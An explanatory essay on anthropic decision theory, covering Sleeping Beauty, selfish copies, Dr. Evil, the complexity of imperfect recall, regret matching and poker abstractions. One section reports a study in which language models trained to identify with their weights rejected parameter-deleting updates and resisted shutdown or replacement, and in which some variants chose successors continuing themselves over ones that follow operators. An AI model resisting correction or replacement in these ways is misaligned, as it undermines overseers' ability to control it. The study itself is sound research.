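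ADT recommends nay because it uses the coin's probability of ½ from before anyone learned their role. This sets aside a credence of 9/10 that everyone accepts, which is a larger step than avoiding a disputed credence, as ADT did in Beauty's case.

### Policies instead of acts

ADT applies a more general idea, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. In a comment on his own essay, Armstrong says ADT "is basically UDT in anthropic situations". The forum essay *SUDT* gives a simple formal version of UDT. A policy assigns an action to every situation in which the agent might have to choose. The modeller works out the outcome each policy would lead to in each possible world. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected value, using the probabilities it started with, and takes the action that policy assigns to its situation.

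An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence, because its policy can specify different actions for different observations. In Christiano's example, N copies of an agent use a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time to check a statement that is as likely to be true as false. Suppose the policy is "bet if the screen shows true", and each bet wins 1 if the statement is true and loses L if it is false. The expected total is ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 0.01N × L, which is positive when L is below 99. An agent with 99 percent credence in the statement would accept the same odds. Choosing a policy in advance also protects an agent that follows EDT from Conitzer's bets in the white and black rooms, because the policy of buying them loses money under the original probabilities.

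The drawback of choosing policies is easier to see in more extreme cases. *SUDT* changes Psy-Kosh's problem so that a million people take part and the coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, the organiser asks everyone to choose H or T. If it lands tails, the organiser asks only one random person. The outcome is good if the coin landed heads and everyone says H, or if it landed tails and the person asked says T. Otherwise it is a disaster. If you are asked, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads. Yet the outcome is good 999 times in 1,000 if everyone's policy is to say T, and only once in 1,000 if everyone's policy is to say H.

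Most people can probably be persuaded to say T, since the person who hears the question on tails reasons just as they do. The same essay's version of the *counterfactual mugging* is harder to accept. The coin has the same bias, but there is only one agent, and a reliable predictor asks it to choose only if the coin lands heads. On heads, H brings the good outcome and T brings disaster. On tails, the predictor brings about the good outcome only if it predicted that the agent would have said T if asked. The best policy is again T. But an agent that hears the question knows for certain that the coin landed heads, so by saying T it knowingly brings about the disaster for a benefit that would have come only on tails.

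A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent that foresees such choices and can modify itself should become updateless, and that most future agents will therefore descend from ones that did. This is a reason to become updateless before the toss. It is less useful to an agent that never made the change and is already facing the predictor.

### Does the question about probability disappear?

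In *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, Armstrong claims that self-locating probabilities don't exist until one specifies some details of an agent's preferences. A probability of 10 percent normally means that I would expect to see such events about a tenth of the time, but once there are copies, it isn't clear who "I" refers to. Dutch books also fail to separate thirding from halving, which Armstrong counts among the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool here.

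The equivalence between the successful pairings supports him. If two people with different credences always act alike, it is hard to say what they disagree about. But this doesn't make all credences equally good. Another essay, *Anthropics*, points out that single halving doesn't reliably lead to the best plan with any standard decision theory. ADT also gives answers in some cases where the rules for credences fail. When there are infinitely many observers, neither thirding nor single halving works, but ADT still does if the agent's utilities are bounded.

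Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, defends a narrower version of the claim, about *pure* self-locating uncertainty, where you know everything about the world except which person in it you are. Suppose an experimenter replaces you with two copies, dyes the left one's hair blue and the right one's green, and tells both about the arrangement. No physical process puts "you" into one of the two bodies, so there is no physical probability for your credence to match. Adlam argues that in betting, such a credence only encodes the agent's goals. For example, suppose both copies can buy a ticket that pays 1 to whoever has blue hair. If they care about their combined money, each should pay up to ½. If they both care only about the copy with blue hair, each should pay up to 1, even though the physical facts are the same.

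On this view, there can be a right answer about how likely each possible world is, but not about how to divide a world's probability among the people or moments in it. Adlam thinks this leads to double halving in Sleeping Beauty, so a philosopher who rejects pure self-locating credences can still have a definite opinion about the coin.

ADT also has to start from some set of probabilities, and it isn't always obvious which. In *An aside on betting in anthropics*, Joe Carlsmith asks how an agent knows what commitments it would have made without credences, and what happens if the earlier standpoint raises the same questions about one's place in the world. In Beauty's case the coin has a known chance, so Sunday's probabilities are a natural choice. Choosing a standpoint is harder for someone who wants to know how common intelligent life is, because that person has never been able to judge the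 matter without already existing. The best policy can depend on the standpoint, as it did with the DNA-reading predictor that Cooper and colleagues discuss.

Carlsmith's main objection is that betting and believing are different activities. A halver who follows EDT can ask for better odds because a copy is betting too, yet still expect to see heads on leaving the room just as strongly as before. Carlsmith also wonders whether there is a multiverse, or whether huge numbers of copies of him exist somewhere, and he takes these to be questions about what is true, not about which policy he would have chosen. In a comment under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong acknowledges that his paper is "an interesting irrelevance" to philosophers of anthropic probability.

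Armstrong later withdrew the strongest form of the claim. In the 2019 post *Anthropic probabilities*, he accepts that these probabilities exist but holds that each answers a different question, and that the decision problem determines which one matters. In his example, an AI creates one person in a tunnel if a fair coin lands heads and 99 if it lands tails. Counting the people in both possible worlds, 1 percent are in the heads world, and this is the thirder's credence in heads. The halver's credence is one half, because heads worlds make up half of the worlds in which somebody is in the tunnel.

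Armstrong thinks the Doomsday argument rests on confusing two such questions. Suppose a world is equally likely to contain 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, who live in numbered rooms starting from 1. In every inhabited world, 90 percent of the people are among the last 90 percent. Among people in room 100, the proportion is 50 percent, because they exist only in the two largest worlds and are among the last 90 percent in the world of 100 people but not in the world of 1,000. Both figures are correct, but someone who finds herself in room 100 might mistakenly use 90 percent.

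This position is more modest than the claim that there is no question to answer. A person in the tunnel who has no bet to make and only wants to know how the coin fell still has to choose between counting people and counting worlds, which is what thirders and halvers disagree about.

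## Decide whose gains count among copies

A Beauty who gives all her money to a cause pays up to 2/3 for the coupon, and she doesn't care which waking earns the money. If she spends it on herself instead, the coupon has no single right price until she decides how much she values money that goes to the other waking or to a copy of her.

### Four preferences and two prices

Armstrong works out the prices for Bostrom's incubator. The two people it may create, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, are alike in everything but name, and on heads the incubator is equally likely to create either one. The table shows the value to Beauty, in each possible world, of everyone there buying the coupon at price x.

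| World | Probability | Altruist who adds | Altruist who averages | "Physically" selfish | "Psychologically" selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | ½ − x | ½ − 3x/4 | ½ − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | ½ | 2/3 | ½ |

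At a price of 0.60, an altruist who adds up everyone's gains buys the coupon, while one who averages them refuses. They agree about the coin, the number of people and that copies choose alike, so neither is mistaken about the world. Armstrong has a machine sell the coupons because a thorough altruist would also care about a human seller's profit.

Averaging can make sense even for one person who wakes twice. In an example from *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011), Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once, and cares only about the pleasure she will remember when the experiment is over. On tails she eats chocolate on both days but remembers only one of them, so the second helping adds nothing to the pleasure she remembers.

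The adding altruist and the physically selfish agent both pay up to 2/3, but the selfish agent's expected gain at any given price is half the altruist's. This difference matters when an agent has mixed motives. An agent who gives equal weight to the sum and the average of the copies' gains pays up to 0.60, while one who gives equal weight to physical selfishness and the average pays up to about 0.57.

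So far the averaging altruist has cared only about the copies. Suppose she also cares about B bystanders who never see a coupon. The average gain on tails is then 2(1 − x)/(2 + B), and the average loss on heads is x/(1 + B). These are equal when

x = (2 + 2B)/(4 + 3B).

The limit is ½ with no bystanders, 4/7 with one, and 11/17 (about 0.65) with ten. It approaches 2/3 as the number of bystanders grows, because two extra people hardly change the size of a large population and their gains nearly add.

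The formula also gives a single halver's credence in tails if she counts the bystanders among the people she might have been. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, counting the ordinary Wednesday waking raised that credence from ½ to 4/7, which equals the price with one bystander. Armstrong regards the bystanders' effect on the price as a close analogue of their effect on credence. Someone who finds it absurd that uninvolved people affect Beauty's credence ought to be equally uneasy about including them in average welfare.

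### Who counts as "me"

Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". They share the same belief but may fight each other, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. Such a preference is *indexical*. Two copies who each want everything for themselves likewise disagree about which outcome is better, even though their minds are identical.

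It is also unclear what each copy wants. In 2011 Armstrong held that every selfish agent pays up to ½, since buying at price x earns a selfish person −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, the same as for someone who averages everyone's gains. A forum user called Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In Beluga's argument, a gnome waits in each of two cells before the toss and adopts the goals of anyone who appears there. A person is certain to appear in his cell on tails and has a ½ chance of appearing there on heads. Because the gnome existed all along, his uncertainty is of the ordinary kind, and seeing someone should raise his credence in tails to 2/3. He should therefore advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3.

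If the people are altruists, the gnome goes wrong by using his updated credence. When advising someone who adds up everyone's gains, he would calculate −x/3 + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) and recommend paying up to 4/5. This repeats the mistake in Psy-Kosh's problem, because it leaves out the gnome with an empty cell, who also cares about the money the person next door loses. If the people are selfish, the gnome with an empty cell has nobody to care about, so the calculation leaves nothing out.

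Armstrong's later paper allows for both prices because it distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, based on two accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the physical account I am this body or organism, and on the psychological account I am whoever carries on my memories and character. The accounts give the same answer in ordinary life, where a person has one body and one stream of memories, but they differ in the world where only Snow White exists. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care what Snow White loses there, because Beauty's own body doesn't exist in that world. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards Snow White as herself, because Snow White has the same mind.

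A physically selfish Beauty might object that she knows she exists, so she shouldn't consider a world without her. This makes no difference to the price, because that world contributes 0 to the sum. Psychological selfishness raises a harder question, because on tails Snow White also has the same mind as Beauty, yet Armstrong's psychologically selfish Beauty ignores her. If "me" meant anyone in this state of mind, Beauty would count both people on tails and would have to decide whether to add or average their gains, which would lead to the same two prices as for the altruists.

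When memories are erased, the body account counts more gains than an account based on shared memories. Beauty has the same body on Monday and Tuesday, so if she cares about that body, she has reason to add both days' winnings. If she cares only about moments that share her memories, she can ignore the other day's winnings each time she wakes.

Any selfish agent neither gains nor loses from what the other copy buys. CDT and EDT therefore recommend the same choice, and the most such an agent will pay is its credence in tails. The dispute between thirders and halvers becomes here a dispute about what a selfish person wants. Armstrong thinks that people should start from their preferences and derive a useful notion of identity from them. This is reasonable advice for people who know what they want, but many people would look to an account of identity to work out what they want.

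### Would a selfish agent stay selfish?

Selfish preferences can change when a copy learns which copy it is. Suppose a psychologically selfish person in the incubator can buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and only the person in Room 1 gets the offer. Before she knows her room, there is an even chance on tails that the other copy will pay. Buying at price x is therefore worth 1 − x on heads and, on average, −x/2 on tails, so she would promise to buy at any price below 2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she would bear the whole loss on tails, so she buys only below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, she would promise to buy and then break the promise. In a comment on his 2011 essay, Armstrong attributes this to the news changing what she values as well as what she knows.

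Wei Dai replied with a case that involves no copies. The organisers tell 99 of 100 strangers how a coin landed and tell the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should apparently pay up to 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. But if being selfish means averaging the gains of everyone who might be you, only the people who heard "heads" count. On average they gain 1 − x if the coin fell heads and lose x if it fell tails, where x is the ticket's price, so you would pay at most ½. Averaging over all hundred people raises the limit back to 0.99. Armstrong's first answer did this, but it is hard to see why a selfish person would include people who heard something different.

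More broadly, a selfish agent may want to stop being selfish. A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, which is about how one might design a selfish agent, gives a simple example. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If you regard both as your future and don't know which you will be, your expected pleasure is ½ × 1 = 0.5 with a selfish chooser and ½ × 2 = 1 with a generous one, so you want the chooser to be generous. But after the copying, a selfish chooser takes the 1 unit.

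If both copies had the same choice, EDT could remove the conflict, because each would expect 2 from giving and 1 from keeping. When only one copy chooses, there is no matching choice, so the agent has to change its values beforehand or bind itself in some other way.

Dai describes three designs:

- The agent cares only about its own perceptions.
- The agent has fixed goals that include a detailed description of itself.
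- The agent begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Agents that care only about their perceptions, or narrow their concern as they observe, would fail the counterfactual mugging, so they would have reason to modify themselves before facing it. An agent with a fixed description of itself is stable, but humans aren't born with one. Dai suggests that a person could freeze their present selfish values, or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it. Someone who goes back to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish.

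None of this gives a copy that already exists a reason to share. It can agree that its predecessor would have wanted it to share and still prefer 1 unit to nothing. Armstrong's consistency principle doesn't constrain selfish copies either.

The wish for both successors to be generous also depends on the agent counting both as itself. An egoist who identifies with its original body wants the other copy to give the original 2 units, but wants the original to keep the 1 unit if it is the one choosing. So the instability argument supports sharing among successors only for agents that already identify with both. Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the instability of indexical values among the unsolved problems of decision theory. Dai adds that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that agents have no such values.

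### Dr. Evil's duplicates

Dr. Evil has a duplicate who will be tortured unless it surrenders, so he also has to ask who counts as "me". Let S be what he loses by surrendering if he is the original, T what he suffers by refusing if he is the duplicate, and d his credence that he is the duplicate. Surrendering is better if dT > (1 − d)S. Elga argues that d should be ½ and takes torture to be worse than giving up the evil plans, so Dr. Evil should surrender.

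Elga defends the ½ with the story of Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of heads and no effect on the duplication. Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should be 10 percent when he wakes, that it should stay there if he learns he is Al, and that it should also stay there if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The last two claims make "heads and Al" one ninth as likely as "tails and Al" and one ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate", so the two tails cases are equally likely. Since the coin is irrelevant to who he is, he should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

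To support the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake on heads and only the duplicate on tails. He argues that whoever wakes learns nothing about the coin. But if Al's credence in being Al were above ½, waking would be evidence for heads, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can doubt this step too. *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (Marcoci, 2018) compares the reasoning to the well-known mistake of thinking that switching doors can't help in the Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects here too that not knowing one's place doesn't justify exact odds.

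These objections don't help Dr. Evil much. If torture is ten times as bad as surrender, he should surrender whenever d is above 1/11. He does better by changing what he wants. Before any duplicate exists, he is sure that he is the original and doesn't care about duplicates, so he would like to fix his goal as "the man on the moon keeps his battlestation". His duplicate would then share that goal and accept torture so that the original could keep the battlestation.

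Dr. Evil could also defend himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it *surrenders*. He should then think he is probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains facing torture if they refuse, and he could respond with millions of his own. Elga calls this a "brain race" and is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on it.

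### What language models count as themselves

A developer can influence what a language model means by "I". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights (the trained parameters), the running instance, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The weights are roughly like a body, except that they can be copied exactly, and the instance is roughly like a single stream of experience. Under the goal and preference definitions, any system with the same goal or preferences counts as the same self.

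Each of the 25 resulting variants learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it is and when it would cease to exist. Another model checked that the answers contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described situations and asked the variants to choose. In one, another deployment has the same weights, memories, goal and preferences as the model, which has to say whether that deployment is "you". In another, a maintainer wants to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work either to that identical deployment or to an unrelated one. The table shows average rates over the five models.

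| What the model identifies with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
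| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The first column is the least surprising because the training text included the criterion for being the same self. The family variants scored low partly because they often called both deployments parts of one lineage, which Hao and Ho counted as "not me". The replacement rates are stronger evidence, since the training text didn't say whether a model should agree to be replaced. In a separate test, the weights variants were 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to reject an update that would delete every copy of their parameters. When the same parameters would survive elsewhere, they mostly accepted shutdown.

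The untrained models' replacement rates are less certain. One of the five, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 20 of 64 responses to each version of the question, and Hao and Ho left out the rest. They trained each variant only once, and all the results are answers to hypothetical questions, from models that had no real copy to protect and no way to make one. Hao and Ho also never asked a model to divide a gain between itself and a copy, so the results don't show which price it would pay for Beauty's coupon.

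Hao and Ho also asked the models to decide how to train a more capable successor in their own model series. Untrained models chose a successor that follows the operator in 96 percent of responses and one trained as a continuation of themselves in 4 percent. The family, goal and preference variants chose a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of responses.

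## Compute strategies for large problems

Once the modeller has decided whose gains count, every path through the decision tree ends in a payoff, and finding the best plan is a computational problem. The absent-minded driver's problem takes one line of algebra because he chooses only one probability. An agent with hundreds of information sets has to choose a lottery over actions for all of them jointly, and even a fast computer may not find the best combination.

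### From a tree to a polynomial and back

A plan's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs of all the endings, each multiplied by the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. The chance probabilities are constants, so the sum is a polynomial in the probabilities that the agent chooses. For the absent-minded driver, it is 4p − 3p², where p is the probability of continuing at each intersection.

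The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose we start with 4p − 3p² and want a decision problem that matches it. We toss a fair coin to decide which of the two terms counts. On heads, Beauty wakes once and wins 8 if she says "go". On tails, she wakes twice, with no memory of the first time, and loses 6 if she says "go" both times. Everything else pays 0. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because each term counts only half the time. If she says "go" with probability p whenever she wakes, her average payoff is ½ × 8p − ½ × 6p², which equals 4p − 3p².

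The driver's trip and this version of Beauty's experiment are therefore the same planning problem, and the best probability in both is ⅔. Under CDT with thirding, Beauty also has no reason to change this probability when she wakes, because saying "go" is worth ⅓ × 8 − ⅔ × 6p, which is 0 at p = ⅔, the same as keeping quiet.

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial whose variables are probabilities into an imperfect-recall problem. Each variable becomes an information set, and each appearance of it in a term becomes a decision. For example, 2x²y − 3xyz becomes a coin toss followed by three decisions. One side of the coin leads twice to the information set for x and once to the one for y, and the other leads once to each of the sets for x, y and z. A method that found the best plan for every imperfect-recall problem would therefore also maximise every such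 polynomial, a task mathematicians already knew to be hard.

### How hard the best plan is to find

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the tree. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved this in 1992, and also proved that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

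Tewolde and colleagues' proof uses a logic puzzle where the aim is to make each letter true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the tree, chance picks one condition, and the agent gives a truth value for each of the condition's three letters in turn. When deciding about A, the agent doesn't know which condition chance picked or what it has already answered. It wins 1 if the condition holds. A fixed plan assigns one truth value to each letter, so a plan that always wins exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

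Finding a nearly best plan is also hard. If every condition has three different letters, an agent that answers at random wins 7/8 of the time, because it loses only when all three answers are wrong. Improving on that is difficult in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether some plan earns a target amount or every plan falls short of it by at least ε, for any fixed ε below 1/8.

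Deciding exactly whether a plan can reach a target is probably harder still. Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan proved in 2020 that this problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, the class of problems that ask whether any real numbers satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The best probabilities may be irrational, so nobody can write them down in full and check them. Suppose the driver's highway has three exits, and the payoff is 1 for leaving at the second or third and 0 otherwise. Driving on with probability p at each exit then earns p − p³ on average, which is greatest at p = 1/√3.

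Forgetting causes no such trouble when an agent has *A-loss recall*, meaning that it loses information only by forgetting its own earlier moves, like the player in the matching game. If it follows a fixed plan, it can work out those moves from the plan, and a computer can find its best plan quickly. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends this result to a larger class of games. The agent in the logic puzzle does not have A-loss recall because it also forgets which letters came up before.

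### Equilibria are easier to find

An agent that can't find the best plan may settle for a CDT equilibrium, a plan it has no reason to change at any single decision. These equilibria are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the payoff polynomial. At a KKT point, no small change to the probabilities raises the payoff to first order, provided that each probability stays between 0 and 1 and the probabilities at each information set still add up to 1.

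For example, when the driver's payoffs are 1, 0 and 2, his plan is worth 1 − p + 2p², which has slope 4p − 1. His three CDT equilibria are p = 0, where the slope is negative but he can't lower p, p = ¼, where the slope is zero, and p = 1, where the slope is positive but he can't raise p.

The table shows how the difficulty depends on the precision required. A fine tolerance here can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, while a moderate one shrinks only polynomially.

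| Task | Fine tolerance | Moderate tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a limit on actions per information set | PLS-complete | fast |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | fast |

*PLS* (polynomial local search) contains problems that one can solve by making one improvement after another until none is left. *CLS* (continuous local search) contains the corresponding problems for smooth functions. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and as hard as anything in it. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in PLS and CLS have no fast solution but are easier than NP-hard problems.

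Without the limit on actions, even an approximate EDT equilibrium is hard to find. Checking one can also be hard, because the agent has to compare every lottery it could use at an information set, whereas checking a CDT equilibrium only requires comparing individual actions. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) ask whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. That would be a weak reason to prefer CDT, since its equilibria are easier to find partly because they include more bad plans.

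Problems with several players are harder. Some games, such as the matching game, have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, and deciding whether a game has even an approximate one is complete for *Σ₂ᵖ*, the class of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. The same is true of EDT equilibria. A CDT equilibrium always exists, and finding one is complete for *PPAD*, the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games with perfect recall.

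When two opposing teams can each agree on a random plan beforehand, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* converts their contest into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. The size of the most compact version is at most about H × (b + 1)^(k + 1), where H is the number of points in the original game tree, b is the largest number of actions at any point, and k measures how much a player can forget. With three actions, each extra unit of k multiplies this limit by four, so the method is practical only when players forget little.

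It can also be hard to calculate the value of better memory. *What You Earn from What You Learn* proves that deciding whether the value of perfect recall reaches a given threshold is NP-hard, even without absentmindedness.

### Regret matching

A computer can look for a CDT equilibrium by starting with any plan and repeatedly adjusting it. The usual method, *gradient descent* (strictly, ascent), moves the plan's probabilities a short way in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. A poorly chosen step size makes the method slow or unstable.

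*Regret matching* (RM) needs no step length. It keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, which starts at 0 and measures how much better the action has done than the agent's actual lottery. In each round, the computer does the following at every information set:

1. Give each action a probability in proportion to its regret, counting negative regrets as 0. If no regret is positive, keep the previous lottery.
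2. For each action, calculate the rate at which the plan's payoff rises with that action's probability. This rate is the visit frequency times the action's value under CDT with thirding.
3. Average these rates using the current probabilities, and add the difference between each action's rate and the average to its regret.

A variant called RM+ also resets negative regrets to 0 after the third step.

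Suppose the driver starts by driving on half the time. The rates are 4e + 2d for driving on and 4d for leaving, where d and e are the probabilities of driving on and leaving. Here they equal 3 and 2, with an average of 2.5. Driving on therefore gets a regret of 0.5 and leaving gets −0.5, which RM+ resets to 0. In the second round he always drives on, which is far too often. Leaving then has a rate of 4 against an average of 2, so he drives on less often in the next rounds.

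| Round | Probability of driving on | Payoff of the plan | Regret for driving on, after the round | Regret for leaving, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.68 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 1.33 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 1.33 | | |

After four updates he is within 0.003 of the best plan. In a large tree, the computer can calculate all the rates for a round with one pass in each direction, so the computation per round grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

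### Results on 61 problems

Until recently, researchers had tested regret matching mainly in two-player games with perfect recall, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues tried it on 61 decision problems whose trees have up to 23 million points. Some simulate tests that evaluators may repeat several times before releasing an AI system. Others resemble Battleship, except that the player forgets every miss, as the medical AI that looks for blood donors does. The rest are random trees.

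They compared RM and RM+ with gradient descent, a more elaborate gradient method called AMSGrad, and Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes. Most runs had a four-hour limit. The table gives, for each method, the share of problems on which it converged, the share on which it matched the best payoff any method found, and its average rank for speed among the eight methods in the study.

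| Method | Converged | Matched the best payoff | Average speed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| RM | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |

Gurobi finished only 17 of the 61 problems, none with much more than 100,000 points. The other methods can handle much larger trees because they search only for a CDT equilibrium.

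Regret matching clearly beat plain gradient descent, even though Tewolde and colleagues reported gradient descent's best result from four step lengths. AMSGrad was more competitive and converged more often than RM+, but its results used the best of 27 settings for each problem, which a user with a new problem would have to search for. It also tended to stop at worse plans. On a Battleship problem with 2.2 million points, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took 3 hours and 13 minutes and reached 16.36.

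The faster methods found a plan as good as Gurobi's on most, but not all, of the problems that Gurobi finished. In the smallest random tree, the best plan earns 0.53 and the faster methods reached about 0.50. Tewolde and colleagues also show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. In one family of problems, an agent faces the same choice up to 100 times in a run, and its payoff from saying "go" with probability x is 10x¹⁰⁰ − 2x⁵⁰ + 0.1. Always saying "go" earns 8.1. But the payoff falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so a method that starts from a random x below that point moves down to x = 0 and stays there, earning 0.1.

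Regret matching can also skip past a good plan. Suppose an agent faces the same choice four times and wins 16 only if it chooses left, left, right, right, in that order. Its best plan is to toss a fair coin each time, which earns 1 on average. If regret matching starts anywhere else, only one action has a positive regret after the first round, so the agent takes that action every time, as the driver did in round 2. The driver recovered because leaving had a high rate. Here both rates are 0, because changing a single choice never wins the prize, so the agent's payoff stays at 0. Gradient descent finds the fair coin if it starts close enough, but in other problems gradient descent gets stuck while regret matching jumps to the best plan. A sensible precaution is to run both from many starting points and keep the best result.

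The benchmark study did not prove that regret matching converges. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that RM+ does. RM+ gets within ε of a CDT equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies this bound by about 16. With several information sets, the bound holds only if the starting regrets are large enough. If they start at 0, as they usually do, the bound grows like 1/ε⁸ instead.

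The proof has to account for rounds of RM+ that make the plan worse, as rounds 2 and 3 did for the driver. As long as the plan is outside the tolerance, the regrets keep growing, and once they are large, each round changes the probabilities only slightly. The method therefore stops overshooting and improves steadily.

Plain RM has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct problems with only two information sets in which the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. RM keeps negative regrets, so an action that did badly early may have a regret of −1,000. If that action now beats the average by 1 each round, RM will not play it for another thousand rounds. RM+ would have reset the action's regret to 0. Plain RM nearly matched RM+ on the benchmarks, so such cases may be rare in practice, but there is little reason to risk them.

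### Forgetting on purpose

Programmers have made poker programs forget in order to make the problem smaller. In the last betting round of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can face more than 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards, even after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. A program can't store a separate strategy for each, so it sorts hands into classes and plays all the hands in a class alike, a simplification called *abstraction*.

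A program with perfect recall must also remember the class of its hand in every earlier round. With 10 classes in each of the four rounds, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible records by the last round. A program that forgets the earlier classes can use the same memory to sort its current hand into 10,000 classes. Giving up old details for finer distinctions in the current round is called *imperfect-recall abstraction*.

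In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009) made an early case for using imperfect recall while acknowledging its drawbacks. Some algorithms stop being well defined when players forget, and others lose their guarantees. One example is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, which runs regret matching at each information set. CFR weights its calculations as if the player had done everything possible to reach that information set. If the player has forgotten how it got there, it may be unclear which actions those would have been.

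Later work restored some of the guarantees. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Marc Lanctot and colleagues, 2012) identified a class of these games in which CFR's regret stays within a known limit, and tested the theory on versions of poker, noughts and crosses, and the dice game Bluff. Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm published further error bounds in 2014 and 2016. In *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský automated the design of abstractions that limit the loss. These results are consistent with the hardness proofs because the designer of an abstraction can choose a harmless kind of forgetting. The designer can also test the resulting strategy in the original game, where players forget nothing.

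By then, imperfect-recall abstraction had already been a key component of Libratus, which defeated leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and of Pluribus, which did the same in games with more players. Sandholm and Noam Brown described the programs in 2018 and 2019.

The methods behind these programs discard all information from earlier rounds, which may be too much. In *KrwEmd*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted the maximum number of classes of hand that an abstraction could distinguish.

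| Betting round | All hands, after merging equivalent suits | Forgetting all earlier rounds | Using all earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Last | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

No more cards are dealt in the last round, so a program that ignores the past can sort hands only by how often they would win, tie or lose now. It therefore treats a hand that was strong all along the same as one that was weak until the last card, while an opponent who has watched the betting would treat them differently.

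Fu and colleagues instead group hands into classes by their chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and in each earlier one. With the same number of classes, their method produced strategies that an ideal opponent could exploit less than those from the methods that discard all history. They tested it in a small variant of hold'em with 40 cards and three betting rounds, because measuring how exploitable a strategy is in the full game takes too much computation.

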